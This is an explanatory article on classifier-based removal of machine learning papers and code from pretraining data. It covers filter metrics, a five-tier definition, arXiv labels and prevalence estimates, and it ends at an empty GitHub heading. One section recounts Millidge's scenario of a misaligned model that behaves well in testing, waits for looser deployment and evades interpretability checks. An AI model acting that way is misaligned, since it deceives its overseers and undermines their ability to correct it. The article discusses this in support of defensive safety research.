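# Classifier-based filtering of machine learning papers and code from pretraining corpora

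## The proposal to keep machine learning research out of training data

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from the text it trains on, which includes many research papers, tutorials, forum threads and source code about how to build language models. One proposal for making AI safer is to delete this material before training starts, so that the model knows less about machine learning. Developers would find it with a classifier, a program that scores how likely each document is to belong to a chosen category. Researchers have built and tested such filters for other subjects, mainly biology that could help someone make a weapon, but filtering out machine learning remains a proposal.

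### Corpora and filters

Training begins with a pretraining corpus, a collection of text and code that can contain trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The model predicts each next token in a passage, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the correct token more likely. The weights come to store facts and programming patterns that help with prediction. Many developers then add midtraining, a shorter phase on higher-quality or specialised data, before turning the model into an assistant.

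Most of the text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, copies web pages in bulk and gives the archive away, and developers strip out the menus, advertisements and duplicates. They usually add denser sources, such as arXiv and GitHub. arXiv is a free server where researchers post papers, including much of the machine learning literature, and GitHub is a site where programmers store and share code. All three sources contain machine learning content, often the same idea in different forms. A training method may have a paper on arXiv, an implementation on GitHub and a dozen blog posts in Common Crawl, so a filter that covers only one source leaves the material in the others.

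Filtering pretraining data is routine. BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, describes training a classifier on good examples, such as Wikipedia entries, and bad ones, such as spam emails, then using it to flag low-quality pages. A safety filter works the same way but targets an unwanted subject. The developer trains a classifier on labelled examples of that subject, runs it over the corpus, removes whatever scores too high and trains a model from scratch on the rest. Experimenters sometimes replace the removed text with random samples of the text they kept, so that a difference in corpus size does not affect the comparison.

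Filtering data before pretraining leaves less to undo later, since a model that has learned to refuse a question may still contain the answer. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that most current methods for reducing unwanted abilities are applied after pretraining and that adversaries can easily bypass them.

### Scoring a filter on 100 documents

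Suppose a corpus holds 100 documents and 10 of them are about machine learning. This true share, 10%, is called the prevalence. The classifier gives each document a score between 0 and 1, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the filter might remove 12 documents, of which 8 are about machine learning and 4 are statistics lectures that resemble machine learning material. The other 2 machine learning documents score too low and stay in the corpus.

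Precision is the share of removed documents that belonged to the target, here 8 out of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of the target that the filter removed, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.73. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a filter that removed all 100 documents would have an F1 of only 0.18, with perfect recall but 10% precision.

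Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other.

| Threshold | Documents removed | Of these, machine learning | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 | 67% | 80% | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 10 | 40% | 100% | 0.57 |

The middle row has the best F1, but F1 weights both kinds of error equally, and a developer may consider one worse than the other. If two leftover documents are enough for the model to learn what the filter was meant to withhold, the bottom row is the better choice, even though it wrongly removes 15 documents.

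### Millidge's 2023 proposal

The AI researcher Beren Millidge set out an early version of the idea in May 2023, motivated by a different concern. Millidge imagined a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, that behaves well under testing and waits for a chance to act. To do this, the model would need to know that it is a model in training, roughly how training works, something about its own architecture, that it will later be deployed under looser constraints, and what its overseers reward and look for. If the overseers use interpretability methods, which read a model's internal computations, it would also need to know that and roughly how to evade them.

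A model could piece nearly all of this together from the internet. Millidge argued that it could not do so from a corpus that omits the subject, which made omission an easy remedy. The bluntest version would exclude the machine learning papers on arXiv, along with LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two sites that host much of the discussion of AI alignment. A laboratory could do this alone or under a joint agreement. Authors could already paste a canary string, a unique run of characters, into a post so that developers could find and exclude it, but this weaker method works only for posts whose authors add one.

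Millidge answered four objections:

1. Some alignment plans depend on AI models to help with the research, and a filtered model would be a poor assistant. The reply was to check the filtered model for safety first and only then train it further on the alignment literature, under close watch.
2. Removing good technical text might make the model worse in general, since training on code seems to help reasoning and machine learning papers might do the same. Millidge doubted this, at least for the forums, because they are so small.
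3. High-quality text is scarce. Millidge had the least sympathy for this one: the forums are a tiny fraction of a trillion-token corpus, and developers already throw away good text for legal reasons.
4. The filter will miss things, and a very capable model might infer the rest. Millidge granted that this could be true but thought the attempt cheap enough to be worth making, the more so because a few sources held perhaps 80% of the material.

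The second reply applies least well to this proposal. It depends on two forums being small, and Millidge said he was less sure about the arXiv papers. A filter meant to limit a model's research skill has to remove the papers and a good deal of code as well.

One reader objected that deleting whole sites was too crude and suggested using GPT-4 to search the corpus for a few narrow topics, such as how developers plan to test models for deception. Such a search would be close to classifier-based filtering. Millidge agreed that the filter could be much more targeted and called the original version the broadest and crudest thing that would work.

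### A different aim: capping research ability

Millidge wanted the model not to know about itself or the people checking it. The same kind of deletion could also limit a model's AI research ability, meaning how well it can do the work of improving AI systems, such as designing and running training experiments and interpreting the results.

The two aims overlap but call for different deletions. Removing a forum post about catching deceptive models matters a lot for Millidge's purpose, but the post does little for someone trying to train a better model. A guide to keeping a training run stable across thousands of chips would help that person a lot and matters little for Millidge's purpose. In Millidge's scenario, the overseers also want the model to stay ignorant, whereas a research cap has to hold against people who want the model's help. These people may include the developer's own staff,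 and they can give the model the missing papers.

### Why anyone would want the cap

The worry is a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI, which then does the next round of research better still. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this possibility for systems that can do every part of AI research and development. But research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. Eth and Davidson compared how fast AI software has been improving with how fast the research effort behind it has had to grow, and found that the improvement probably outpaces the effort. In their model, that is enough for progress to keep accelerating even with no new computer chips. They treat the limited computing power for experiments and the months a training run takes as serious obstacles, but think developers could plausibly work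 around both.

They give two reasons for concern. The first is that dangerous abilities might arrive before anyone has safeguards for them. The second is that most proposals for governing AI rely on hardware, for instance by tracking chips or requiring safety tests for models above a computing threshold, and these proposals would no longer work well if the gains came from software. A data filter at least doesn't depend on hardware, since it targets what the automated researcher knows.

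This was largely a forecast in early 2025, but by late 2026 there were measurements. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this estimate. Scores on Anthropic's version of a composite benchmark index have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions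 to the most important parts of model training.

Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated doubling ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust. A speed-up still seems well supported, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power spent on training, does not explain it.

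A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through why; Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment. Progress in capabilities comes from two sources that multiply together: training compute, and "compute multipliers", the better algorithms that get more out of each unit of it. A fourfold multiplier lets a developer train with 25 units of compute a model that used to take 100. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add:

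growth in capabilities = growth in compute + growth in multipliers

If compute keeps growing at its old pace, the whole increase in total growth has to come from the multipliers. To double total growth, the multipliers would have to grow 3 times as fast as before if compute had been growing at the same rate as them, or 2.5 times as fast if it had been growing at half their rate. Cotra puts the range at 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain.

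Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra makes the very simple assumption that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the pace of discovery scales with the square root of labour. Speeding up discovery by 2 to 3 times then takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, which raises the estimate to about 10 times the labour. Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain, though Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

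Because of the square root, a filter would have to reduce the labour speed-up a lot to slow the discovery of new multipliers much. On the same assumptions, halving the speed-up from 10 to 5 would slow discovery by only about 30%. If much of the present speed-up comes from ordinary programming help, removing machine learning papers would leave most of that help in place.

In June 2026, Anthropic said that AI able to design its own successors could raise the risk of humans losing control, and that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Yet research ability is also a selling point for the company. In a video for investors that Willison (2026) transcribed in November, Anthropic predicted that Claude would come to discover compute multipliers "entirely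 by itself" and presented the multipliers as a competitive advantage.

### What developers have done so far

The closest thing to a research cap in a released product is a restriction on use. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Fable 5, the document describing the model and its safety tests, that it had made the model less effective on requests about frontier language model development, such as building pretraining pipelines. According to the passage Willison quotes, the methods included altering the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activity, and Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic would not notify users. After researchers protested, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make the limits visible.

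Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, objected that this restrained the wrong people. He argued that if the aim is to slow self-improvement, the laboratory with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have it. Anthropic was doing the opposite. Howard does not want a slowdown himself and was objecting to the inconsistency. A pretraining filter would partly meet this objection because it shapes the weights, so every copy of the model, including the developer's, starts with the same gap in knowledge. A developer may hesitate for the same reason, since keeping a model that can do AI research for its own use would require training a second, unfiltered model or putting the knowledge back.

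No developer appears to have reported filtering machine learning content out of a corpus to limit a model's research ability. This is weak evidence that none has done so, since companies disclose little about their data. *Deep Ignorance*, a post by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, notes that developers who mention safety filtering describe neither their methods nor how much they removed. The closest published experiment, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), had a different purpose. It removed text that discusses AI systems, 9.30% of the pretraining data, to test whether such text affects how well-behaved a model becomes. That filter would target a novel about a rogue robot but might not target a paper on faster matrix multiplication.

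The case for a research cap therefore rests on inference from other subjects, chiefly the biothreat filtering that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested in *Deep Ignorance* and the medical filtering of Rathi and Radford. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this inference some support, since it judges that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Machine learning is a broad domain, but it shares its mathematics and most of its programming with work that nobody wants to remove, and doing research takes skill as well as facts. Results from biology or medicine may therefore apply only in part.

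## Which documents count as machine learning

Measuring a filter's errors requires a written definition of what it should remove. In the earlier example, the filter removed 8 documents about machine learning and 4 statistics lectures from a corpus of 100 documents, which gave a precision of 67% and a recall of 80%. If the developer decides that statistics lectures also belong to the target, and the corpus holds 10 of them, the target grows to 20 documents. The filter has removed 12 of those and nothing else, so precision rises to 100% and recall falls to 60%, although neither the filter nor the corpus has changed.

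Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024), in *AI on AI*, note that the field has no clear, widely accepted criteria for identifying AI papers. In an earlier comparison, *Identifying AI Research*, Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023) ran four methods over 72 million publications: a keyword search, an automatic subject index, a classifier trained on arXiv's labels and a map of papers clustered by citation. At least one method flagged 5 million publications as relevant to AI or machine learning, but all four agreed on only about 595,000. Part of the disagreement comes from errors, since the keyword search missed half the papers from leading AI conferences. The methods also use different definitions. The subject index compares each paper with text from Wikipedia articles and their sources, while the classifier learns from the labels that authors chose.

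Rathi and Radford wrote a definition of medical content for their filter. It included clinical information, medical devices, human physiology, virology and neurology, and excluded psychiatry, public health, wellness and non-medical biochemistry. They took their topics mostly from the three sets of medical questions on which they planned to test the models, which may be why they left out psychiatry, a field that a doctor might include. A developer filtering machine learning could likewise start from the research tasks that the model should fail, and list what a person would need to know to do them.

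Annotators then have to be able to apply the list. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. They drafted definitions, had a large language model label sample pages, and revised the definitions after reading the results. When the model did not reliably distinguish "comment section" from "discussion forum", they merged the two. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025), a labelled collection of 24 trillion tokens of web text, requires that annotators using any such scheme agree on a document's label far more often than they would by chance. It also allows a second subject label when a page fits two subjects, which would suit a page on machine learning in biology.

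### Five tiers

A developer might want to remove papers on training large models but keep a tutorial on detecting spam. A single label for machine learning can't separate the two, so the scheme below has five tiers, starting with the material closest to frontier AI research.

| Tier | Contents | A clear example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Methods for training large models | Model designs, training algorithms, data preparation, ways to split a run across many chips, and code for any of these | A paper on how a language model improves as training compute grows |
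| 2. Other machine learning research and framework code | New learning methods of any kind, and general libraries such as PyTorch, which programmers use to build neural networks | A paper on a new way to train small image classifiers |
| 3. Applied machine learning and tutorials | Known methods used on some other problem, and introductory teaching | A guide to predicting house prices |
| 4. Supporting subjects | Optimisation, statistics, linear algebra, and programming for GPUs, the chips that do most AI training | A textbook chapter on eigenvalues |
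| 5. News and general talk about AI | Business news, policy and opinion | A report on an AI company's share price |

A developer picks a cut-off tier and removes it along with every lower-numbered tier. A cut at tier 3 removes nearly everything ordinarily called machine learning. A cut at tier 4 also removes a good deal of mathematics, which weakens the model's other abilities. Tier 5 comes last because a model learns very little about building AI from news, but a developer could remove tier 5 and keep tier 4. Someone with Millidge's aim would want to do this, since much of the general discussion of how people test and oversee AI models is in tier 5.

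Measured precision depends heavily on the cut-off. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) checked 100 papers that a search for AI-related phrases had found in the scientific literature. Of these, 14 belonged to AI fields such as computer vision, 69 applied AI to something else and 17 were false positives. If the AI fields correspond roughly to tiers 1 and 2, the search had a precision of 14% with a cut-off at tier 2 and 83% with a cut-off at tier 3.

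Many documents fit more than one tier. A simple rule is to assign each document to the lowest-numbered tier that a substantial part of it fits, but the developer still has to decide how much is substantial. In Rathi and Radford's web corpus, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, while 37% were more than 10% medical. Machine learning is probably rarer on the web than medicine, but the developer would still have to decide whether two paragraphs on training methods are a substantial part of a long article on data centres.

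### Borderline documents

| Document | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paper that predicts protein structures with a standard neural network | 3 | The problem is biological and the method already exists |
| Statistics lecture on logistic regression | 4 | Medicine and economics use the same technique |
| Fast matrix-multiplication kernel (a small program that runs on a GPU) | 4 | Physics simulations need it too |
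| News story on a chatbot | 5 | It describes the product and gives no account of how to train one |
| Forum thread on why a large training run became unstable | 1 | It contains practical knowledge of large-scale training, however informal |
| Tutorial on adapting a small language model to sort customer emails | 3 | It teaches readers to use existing tools |
| Proof about optimisation across a network of computers, from a machine learning conference | 4 | The result concerns optimisation in general |
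| Study of an online drug market, from a web conference | None | It has nothing to do with machine learning |

Small changes would move several of these to a different tier. If the protein paper introduced a new network design that other researchers could reuse, it would belong in tier 2. *Bridging AI and Science* (2024) sorts such papers by whether the main problem comes from a traditional science and, separately, whether the main method uses AI. A paper that meets both criteria usually belongs in tier 3, but a filter must also check whether the method would be useful outside the paper's own field.

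Logistic regression is hard to place because the mathematics is identical on both sides of the line. It estimates the probability p of a yes-or-no outcome from inputs x₁ to xₙ:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b))

Each w is a weight fitted to data, and b is a constant. A neural network with a single unit can perform this calculation. A lecture that uses the formula to estimate the risk of a heart attack belongs in tier 4, and one that uses it as the first step towards building neural networks belongs in tier 3. The equations are the same in both, so an annotator has to go by the lecture's purpose.

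The kernel is similarly hard to classify because the same file can appear in a weather model and in a library for training language models. A version written for the layers of a large language model would move to tier 1. An annotator may need to see the rest of the repository to decide the tier.

The last two rows describe real papers that Schoeberl and colleagues list among those their classifier failed to flag. They counted both as errors because they assumed a good method should return every paper from a top AI conference. Under the tier scheme, the drug-market study should not be flagged, and neither should the optimisation proof if the developer sets the cutoff at tier 3.

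### arXiv's categories as labels

Training a classifier takes thousands of labelled examples, which arXiv provides for free. Authors choose one primary category for each paper and can cross-list it in others, and volunteer moderators review the choices. The table gives the scope of the five main categories from arXiv's *Category Taxonomy*. The counts, which Toney-Wails and colleagues collected in October 2022, cover papers since 2010.

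| Category | Scope | Primary | Cross-listed | Primary share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cs.LG | All aspects of machine learning research | 55,991 | 64,534 | 46% |
| stat.ML | Machine learning with a statistical or theoretical grounding | 13,516 | 42,412 | 24% |
| cs.CL | Natural language processing | 28,914 | 7,860 | 79% |
| cs.CV | Image processing, pattern recognition and scene understanding | 63,016 | 19,744 | 76% |
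| cs.AI | Other AI, such as expert systems, theorem proving and planning | 14,615 | 36,332 | 29% |

A filter that used only primary labels would miss more than half the papers with a cs.LG label, unless it also covered those papers' primary categories. Including cross-listed papers would recover them, but would also admit papers from other sciences that only touch on machine learning.

Researchers disagree on which categories to combine. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counts all five, plus robotics (cs.RO) and neural and evolutionary computing (cs.NE). *Quantifying the Benefit* leaves out language, vision and robotics. *GIANTS* (2026) groups cs.LG, cs.AI, cs.NE and multiagent systems (cs.MA) together, and puts language, vision and statistics in separate groups. The choice matters for tier 1 because the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language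 models, has cs.CL as its primary category and cs.LG only as a cross-list. A filter that checked only primary labels and used either of the two narrower groupings would leave that paper in the corpus.

Even with the right combination, the categories don't match the tiers. arXiv accepts applications of machine learning as primary cs.LG papers, so a paper modeling hospital readmissions (tier 3) can be in the same category as one on a new training algorithm (tier 1 or 2). No category corresponds to tier 1, so a developer who wants to remove only that tier would have to label examples separately. The AI Index report mentioned in 2021 that arXiv might create finer categories for machine learning, but the taxonomy still has the single broad cs.LG.

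Relevant papers also appear in other arXiv categories. Work on splitting a training run across thousands of chips fits cs.DC, the category for distributed and cluster computing, and work on AI chips fits cs.AR, for hardware. Optimisation has a mathematics category, math.OC. arXiv also lists neural networks under a branch of condensed matter physics and machine learning under a branch of nonlinear science. Papers on the same topic can be filed in different fields. *Beyond original Research Articles Categorization via NLP* (2023) gives the example of two brain cancer studies, one filed under computer science because it uses AI and the other under statistics.

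A classifier can inherit these gaps. Schoeberl and colleagues trained a classifier on six categories and used arXiv papers outside them as non-AI examples. A paper on large-scale training filed only under cs.DC would have counted as non-AI, which would teach the classifier to let similar text through.

The labels also transfer imperfectly to other text. Toney-Wails and colleagues trained one classifier on arXiv labels and another on labels from OpenAI's GPT models, then ran both on papers from 13 leading AI conferences. The classifier trained on GPT labels reached 82% accuracy, nine percentage points higher than the one trained on arXiv labels. The test counts every paper from those conferences as AI, including the drug-market study, so some of the apparent errors may be correct classifications. Still, conference papers resemble arXiv papers much more closely than blog posts and source code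 do. arXiv categories look useful for a quick first sort of research papers, but they can't serve as the ground truth for a filter that covers the web and GitHub.

### Subject matter and influence on ability

A developer could settle every borderline case and still remove the wrong text. Rathi and Radford distinguish text that contains knowledge of a subject from text that makes a model better at it. They want to remove the text that makes a model better, but their classifier finds the text that contains knowledge, because people and models can label that by reading.

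A document's influence on an ability is the difference in that ability between a model trained with the document and an otherwise identical model trained without it. Measuring this directly would take a separate training run for every document, so researchers estimate it. Rathi and Radford suggest that future filters could use these estimates instead of subject labels.

A news story on a chatbot is about AI but would hardly help anyone do AI research, whereas a linear algebra textbook might help a great deal without mentioning AI. Useful text can also appear in a document on another subject. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model whose training documents were in English but occasionally quoted French. The model still learned some basic French, and a filter that removed French documents would have kept those pages.

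In medicine, subject matter was a good stand-in. Filtering by it lowered models' scores to around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and Rathi and Radford conclude that the stand-in generally works well at scale. But such exams depend heavily on facts that appear mostly in medical text, such as which drug treats which disease. Many other fields use the skills of an AI researcher, such as finding bugs in a large program or judging whether a difference between two results is noise. A model could learn these skills from physics papers, statistics courses and programming forums. Some of that material is in tier 4, but much of it is in no tier.

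Some indirect evidence suggests that general text matters in this way. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* describes mathematics as beneficial for reasoning, though mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl. In one experiment, its developers gave a small model 80 billion tokens of additional training. The model solved 4.8% of a set of school-level word problems after training on general web text, and 21.3% after training on mathematical web pages selected by subject label. They did not test whether the gain in mathematics extends to AI research, but that research uses a lot of mathematics.

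Wettig and colleagues came closer to measuring influence itself. They trained 512 small models on different mixtures of their 24 topics, then fitted a statistical model to the results to predict the best mixture for a given test. For MMLU, which tests academic and professional knowledge, the predicted best mixture contained much more text on science and technology. For HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations, it contained more on hobbies, fashion and beauty. In a parallel experiment on formats, the predicted best mixture for HellaSwag contained more tutorials. Some of the HellaSwag results are unsurprising, since many of its questions come from how-to articles, but the method doesn't require guessing in advance which text will help.

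A developer could run the same experiment on the five tiers, varying the amount of each, to find out whether tier 4 contributes more to research ability than tier 3. The obstacle is model size, since the models in Wettig and colleagues' experiment had 50 million parameters, far too few to do any AI research. Rathi and Radford had a milder version of this problem, as only their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, were good enough at medical questions for the effect of filtering to show. The developer could instead score small models on how well they predict the text of machine learning papers, but that would again measure knowledge of the subject rather than research ability.

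## How much of the web, arXiv and GitHub is machine learning

Tiers 1 to 3, which cover what people ordinarily call machine learning, probably make up 0.1% to 1% of web text, at least 8% of arXiv and 0.7% to 4% of public code. No published count uses the five tiers, so these figures come mostly from counts of neighbouring subjects, such as mathematics and computing, plus some assumptions. The web figure is the least certain. It also matters most, because the web is so large that a tenth of a percentage point of it is more text than most of the machine learning on arXiv.

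### Three ways to count

The simplest way to estimate the share of machine learning is to read a random sample of documents. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* used a random set of 2,017 web pages to check its labels. If 6 pages in a sample of that size were about machine learning, the estimate would be 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1% to 0.65%. If none were, the share would probably be below 0.15%.

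Readers also disagree about what they have read. The developers of Essential-Web had six people label 1,150 documents by subject, page type, depth of reasoning and education level, then measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 0 means two annotators agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Pairs of people scored between 0.38 and 0.54. Each person agreed more with two strong language models than with the other people, so a hand-labelled sample is a less reliable standard than it seems.

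A language model can assign every page a subject from a fixed list, called a taxonomy, which makes it possible to count the pages on each listed subject but not on any other. Doing this well takes a lot of compute. For Essential-Web, a model with 32 billion parameters labelled 104.6 million pages, and a model about one-sixtieth of the size was trained to imitate it. The smaller model then labelled the other 23.5 billion or so pages, which took about a week on 512 chips.

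The third method is to train a classifier for one subject, run it over the corpus and count the documents it flags. This takes little compute and works for any subject, but the count includes the classifier's mistakes.

### Correcting a classifier's count

Two numbers describe those mistakes. One is recall, the share of machine learning documents that the classifier flags. The other is the false positive rate, the share of all other documents that it flags wrongly. Every flagged document comes from one of these two groups, so:

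flagged share = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Collecting the terms that contain prevalence gives:

flagged share = false positive rate + prevalence × (recall − false positive rate)

and therefore:

prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

Epidemiologists use the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

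If a classifier with a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 1% flags 1.89% of a corpus, the prevalence of machine learning documents is (0.0189 − 0.01) ÷ (0.9 − 0.01), or 1%. In a million documents, the classifier would correctly flag 9,000 of the 10,000 on machine learning and wrongly flag 9,900 of the other 990,000, so more than half of the flagged documents would not be about machine learning.

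The trouble with rare content is that the false positive rate is about as large as the thing being measured. Keeping the flagged share at 1.89% and the recall at 0.9, small changes in the assumed false positive rate have a large effect:

| Assumed false positive rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.55% |
| 1.0% | 1.00% |
| 1.5% | 0.44% |
| 1.89% | 0% |
| 2.0% | −0.1% |

Recall matters much less. If it were 0.7 instead of 0.9, the estimate would rise only from 1% to 1.3%.

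A developer therefore needs many labelled documents to measure the false positive rate precisely enough. Reading 1,000 documents on other subjects would measure a rate of 1% to within about 0.6 percentage points, so the prevalence could be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.7%. Estimating the prevalence to within 0.1 points would take about 47,000 such documents. A developer who read a random sample instead of using a classifier would need about 38,000 for the same precision.

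The classifier helps if the developer uses it to split the corpus into flagged and unflagged documents. In the example, about 48% of flagged documents are machine learning. Reading 500 of them would measure this share to within 4 or 5 percentage points, which is enough to show that flagged machine learning documents make up 0.9% of the corpus, give or take 0.1 points. The machine learning that the classifier missed, about one in every thousand unflagged documents, is still hard to measure, so this method gives a good lower bound on the total but a poor upper bound.

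Mathematics is a real example of the problem. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* compared its subject labels with fastText, a simple and very fast type of classifier, on the sample of 104.6 million pages, and measured recall on pages from 42 hand-checked mathematics websites.

| Method | Share of pages flagged | Recall on the checked sites |
|---|---|---|
| Subject label for mathematics | 0.5% | 98.0% |
| fastText, threshold 0.5 | 3.8% | 74.6% |
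| fastText, threshold 0.1 | 47.9% | 98.5% |

Mathematics clearly does not make up half the web. If its true share is close to 0.5%, then fastText had a false positive rate of about 3.4% even at the higher threshold, and roughly nine in ten of the pages it flagged were about something else. Its developers call it a simple baseline, and better training would help. But Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CC-Math*, had the same difficulty collecting mathematics from Common Crawl. Because mathematics makes up less than 1% of the archive, they found it extremely hard to label a reference set by hand, and precision collapsed when they tried to raise recall. They gave up on a classifier and pooled the URLs that earlier projects had found.

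### The web

Essential-Web began with 248.4 billion pages from Common Crawl. Its developers removed duplicates, non-English pages and low-quality text, which left 23.6 billion documents and 24 trillion tokens. Percentages of Essential-Web therefore describe only the tenth of the pages that remained after cleaning. The cleaning slightly favoured technical material, because pages that looked like mathematics or code could skip some quality checks. The crawls run from 2013 to September 2024, so they miss the last two years of writing about AI.

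The subject labels follow a library scheme similar to the Dewey Decimal System. Each digit narrows the subject, so 5 is science, 51 is mathematics and 512 is algebra. Mathematics accounts for 116 million documents, or about 0.5%. The two main computing codes, 004 and 005, account for 7.5%. Much of that is probably technical support, because the websites used to check the computing labels include forums about hardware and malware as well as GitHub and Stack Overflow.

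The library scheme is designed to match Dewey, where artificial intelligence is 006.3. The 7.5% figure covers only 004 and 005, so it would leave out any page whose main label is AI. The labels are public on the dataset's page, *Essential-Web*, and a developer could count the 006 pages with a short query. However, the third digit is not reliable enough to make this the first check to run, because agreement falls as the codes get finer.

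The larger labelling model's agreement with two reference models (κ) was 0.88 on the first digit, 0.81 on the second and 0.64 on the third. A small false positive rate causes the most error when a subject is rare and identified by its third digit.

Machine learning's share of documents may also understate its share of tokens. The average Essential-Web document has about 1,000 tokens. Judging by the sizes of the subsets that the developers extracted, the better programming pages average 3,400 and the better mathematics pages about 1,500. If machine learning pages are similarly long, 0.5% of documents could be 1% or more of the text a model trains on.

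Wettig and colleagues counted tokens directly, using their WebOrganizer system to sort a cleaned 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl into the 24 topics described earlier. None of the topics is AI, because they merged less common subjects into broader ones to keep the list short. A page on machine learning research would usually fall under science and technology, which has 4.1% of the tokens, or software development, which has about 2.2%. If the labels are right, tiers 1 to 4 together make up at most 6.3% of the tokens.

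The ceiling also makes hand-labelling more efficient. Suppose machine learning is 1% of the web and all of it is in those two topics. It would then make up about 16% of their pages. Reading 1,000 pages from the two topics would measure machine learning's share of the web to within about 0.14 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for 1,000 random web pages. This method would still miss machine learning pages that WebOrganizer had put under other topics.

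Without such a sample, the share has to be estimated from proxies. For computing pages, one proxy is the share of GitHub projects related to AI, which is between 0.7% and 4.1%, for reasons explained below. For science pages, another proxy comes from a comparison of four methods by Schoeberl and colleagues. Of 72 million publications, 0.8% were flagged by all four methods and 6.9% by at least one.

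- **Low estimate:** 0.7% of the computing pages plus 0.8% of the science pages comes to about 0.09% of the web, or 20 billion tokens in a corpus the size of Essential-Web.
- **High estimate:** 4.1% of the computing pages, counted double because technical pages are long, plus 6.9% of the science pages comes to about 0.9%, or 220 billion tokens.

The range for mathematics is wider than tenfold, even though people have been collecting mathematics from the web for years. Among the open datasets that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues compare, those built only from Common Crawl range from 8.5 billion to 264 billion tokens. Some have stricter quality thresholds than others, and many lost equations and code when web pages were converted to plain text. Definitions of mathematics also differ. When the Essential-Web developers applied their labels to FineMath, a well-known mathematics dataset, only 61.9%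 of its documents counted as mathematics. Most of the common subjects among the rest were related fields, such as physics and economics.

*Alignment Pretraining* reports a much larger figure. Its blocklist removed 9.30% of the training data for discussing AI. In WebOrganizer, science and technology, software development and ordinary software use together make up 9.0%. The two corpora differ, but it seems unlikely that AI takes up as much of the web as all of those subjects combined. A list of terms will also catch pages that only mention AI, such as a review of a phone with an AI camera. The 9.30% is best read as an upper bound on tiers 1, 2, 3 and 5 combined, with many false positives.

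### arXiv

Counting is easier on arXiv because every paper is labeled with its categories. Toney-Wails and colleagues counted 176,052 papers with one of the five main machine learning categories as their primary category as of October 2022. Each paper has only one primary category, so none is counted twice.

The same categories had 170,882 cross-listings. Adding these to the primary total would count some papers twice, such as the 2017 transformer paper. The number of distinct papers is between 176,000, if every cross-listed paper also has a primary label in one of the five categories, and 347,000, if none does. arXiv held a little over 2 million papers at the time, so the share was about 8% to 16%.

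MathPile, which Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues list, is a collection of arXiv papers, textbooks and reference pages that averages 13,000 tokens per document. At 10,000 to 20,000 tokens per paper, the machine learning papers of 2022 came to between 1.8 billion and 6.9 billion tokens. The lower figure is still a minimum because papers stay on arXiv once posted. The field has grown a great deal since 2022, and a fourfold increase would raise the upper figure to about 28 billion.

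Papers also appear outside arXiv. Wettig and colleagues classified 2.7% of their web tokens as academic writing, such as papers, abstracts and theses. In a corpus the size of Essential-Web, that share would be about 650 billion tokens. If machine learning makes up the same share of this text as it does of scientific publications, Common Crawl holds 5 to 45 billion tokens of academic writing on the subject. Some of that will be copies of arXiv papers, which would remain if a developer deleted only the arXiv collection.

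### GitHub

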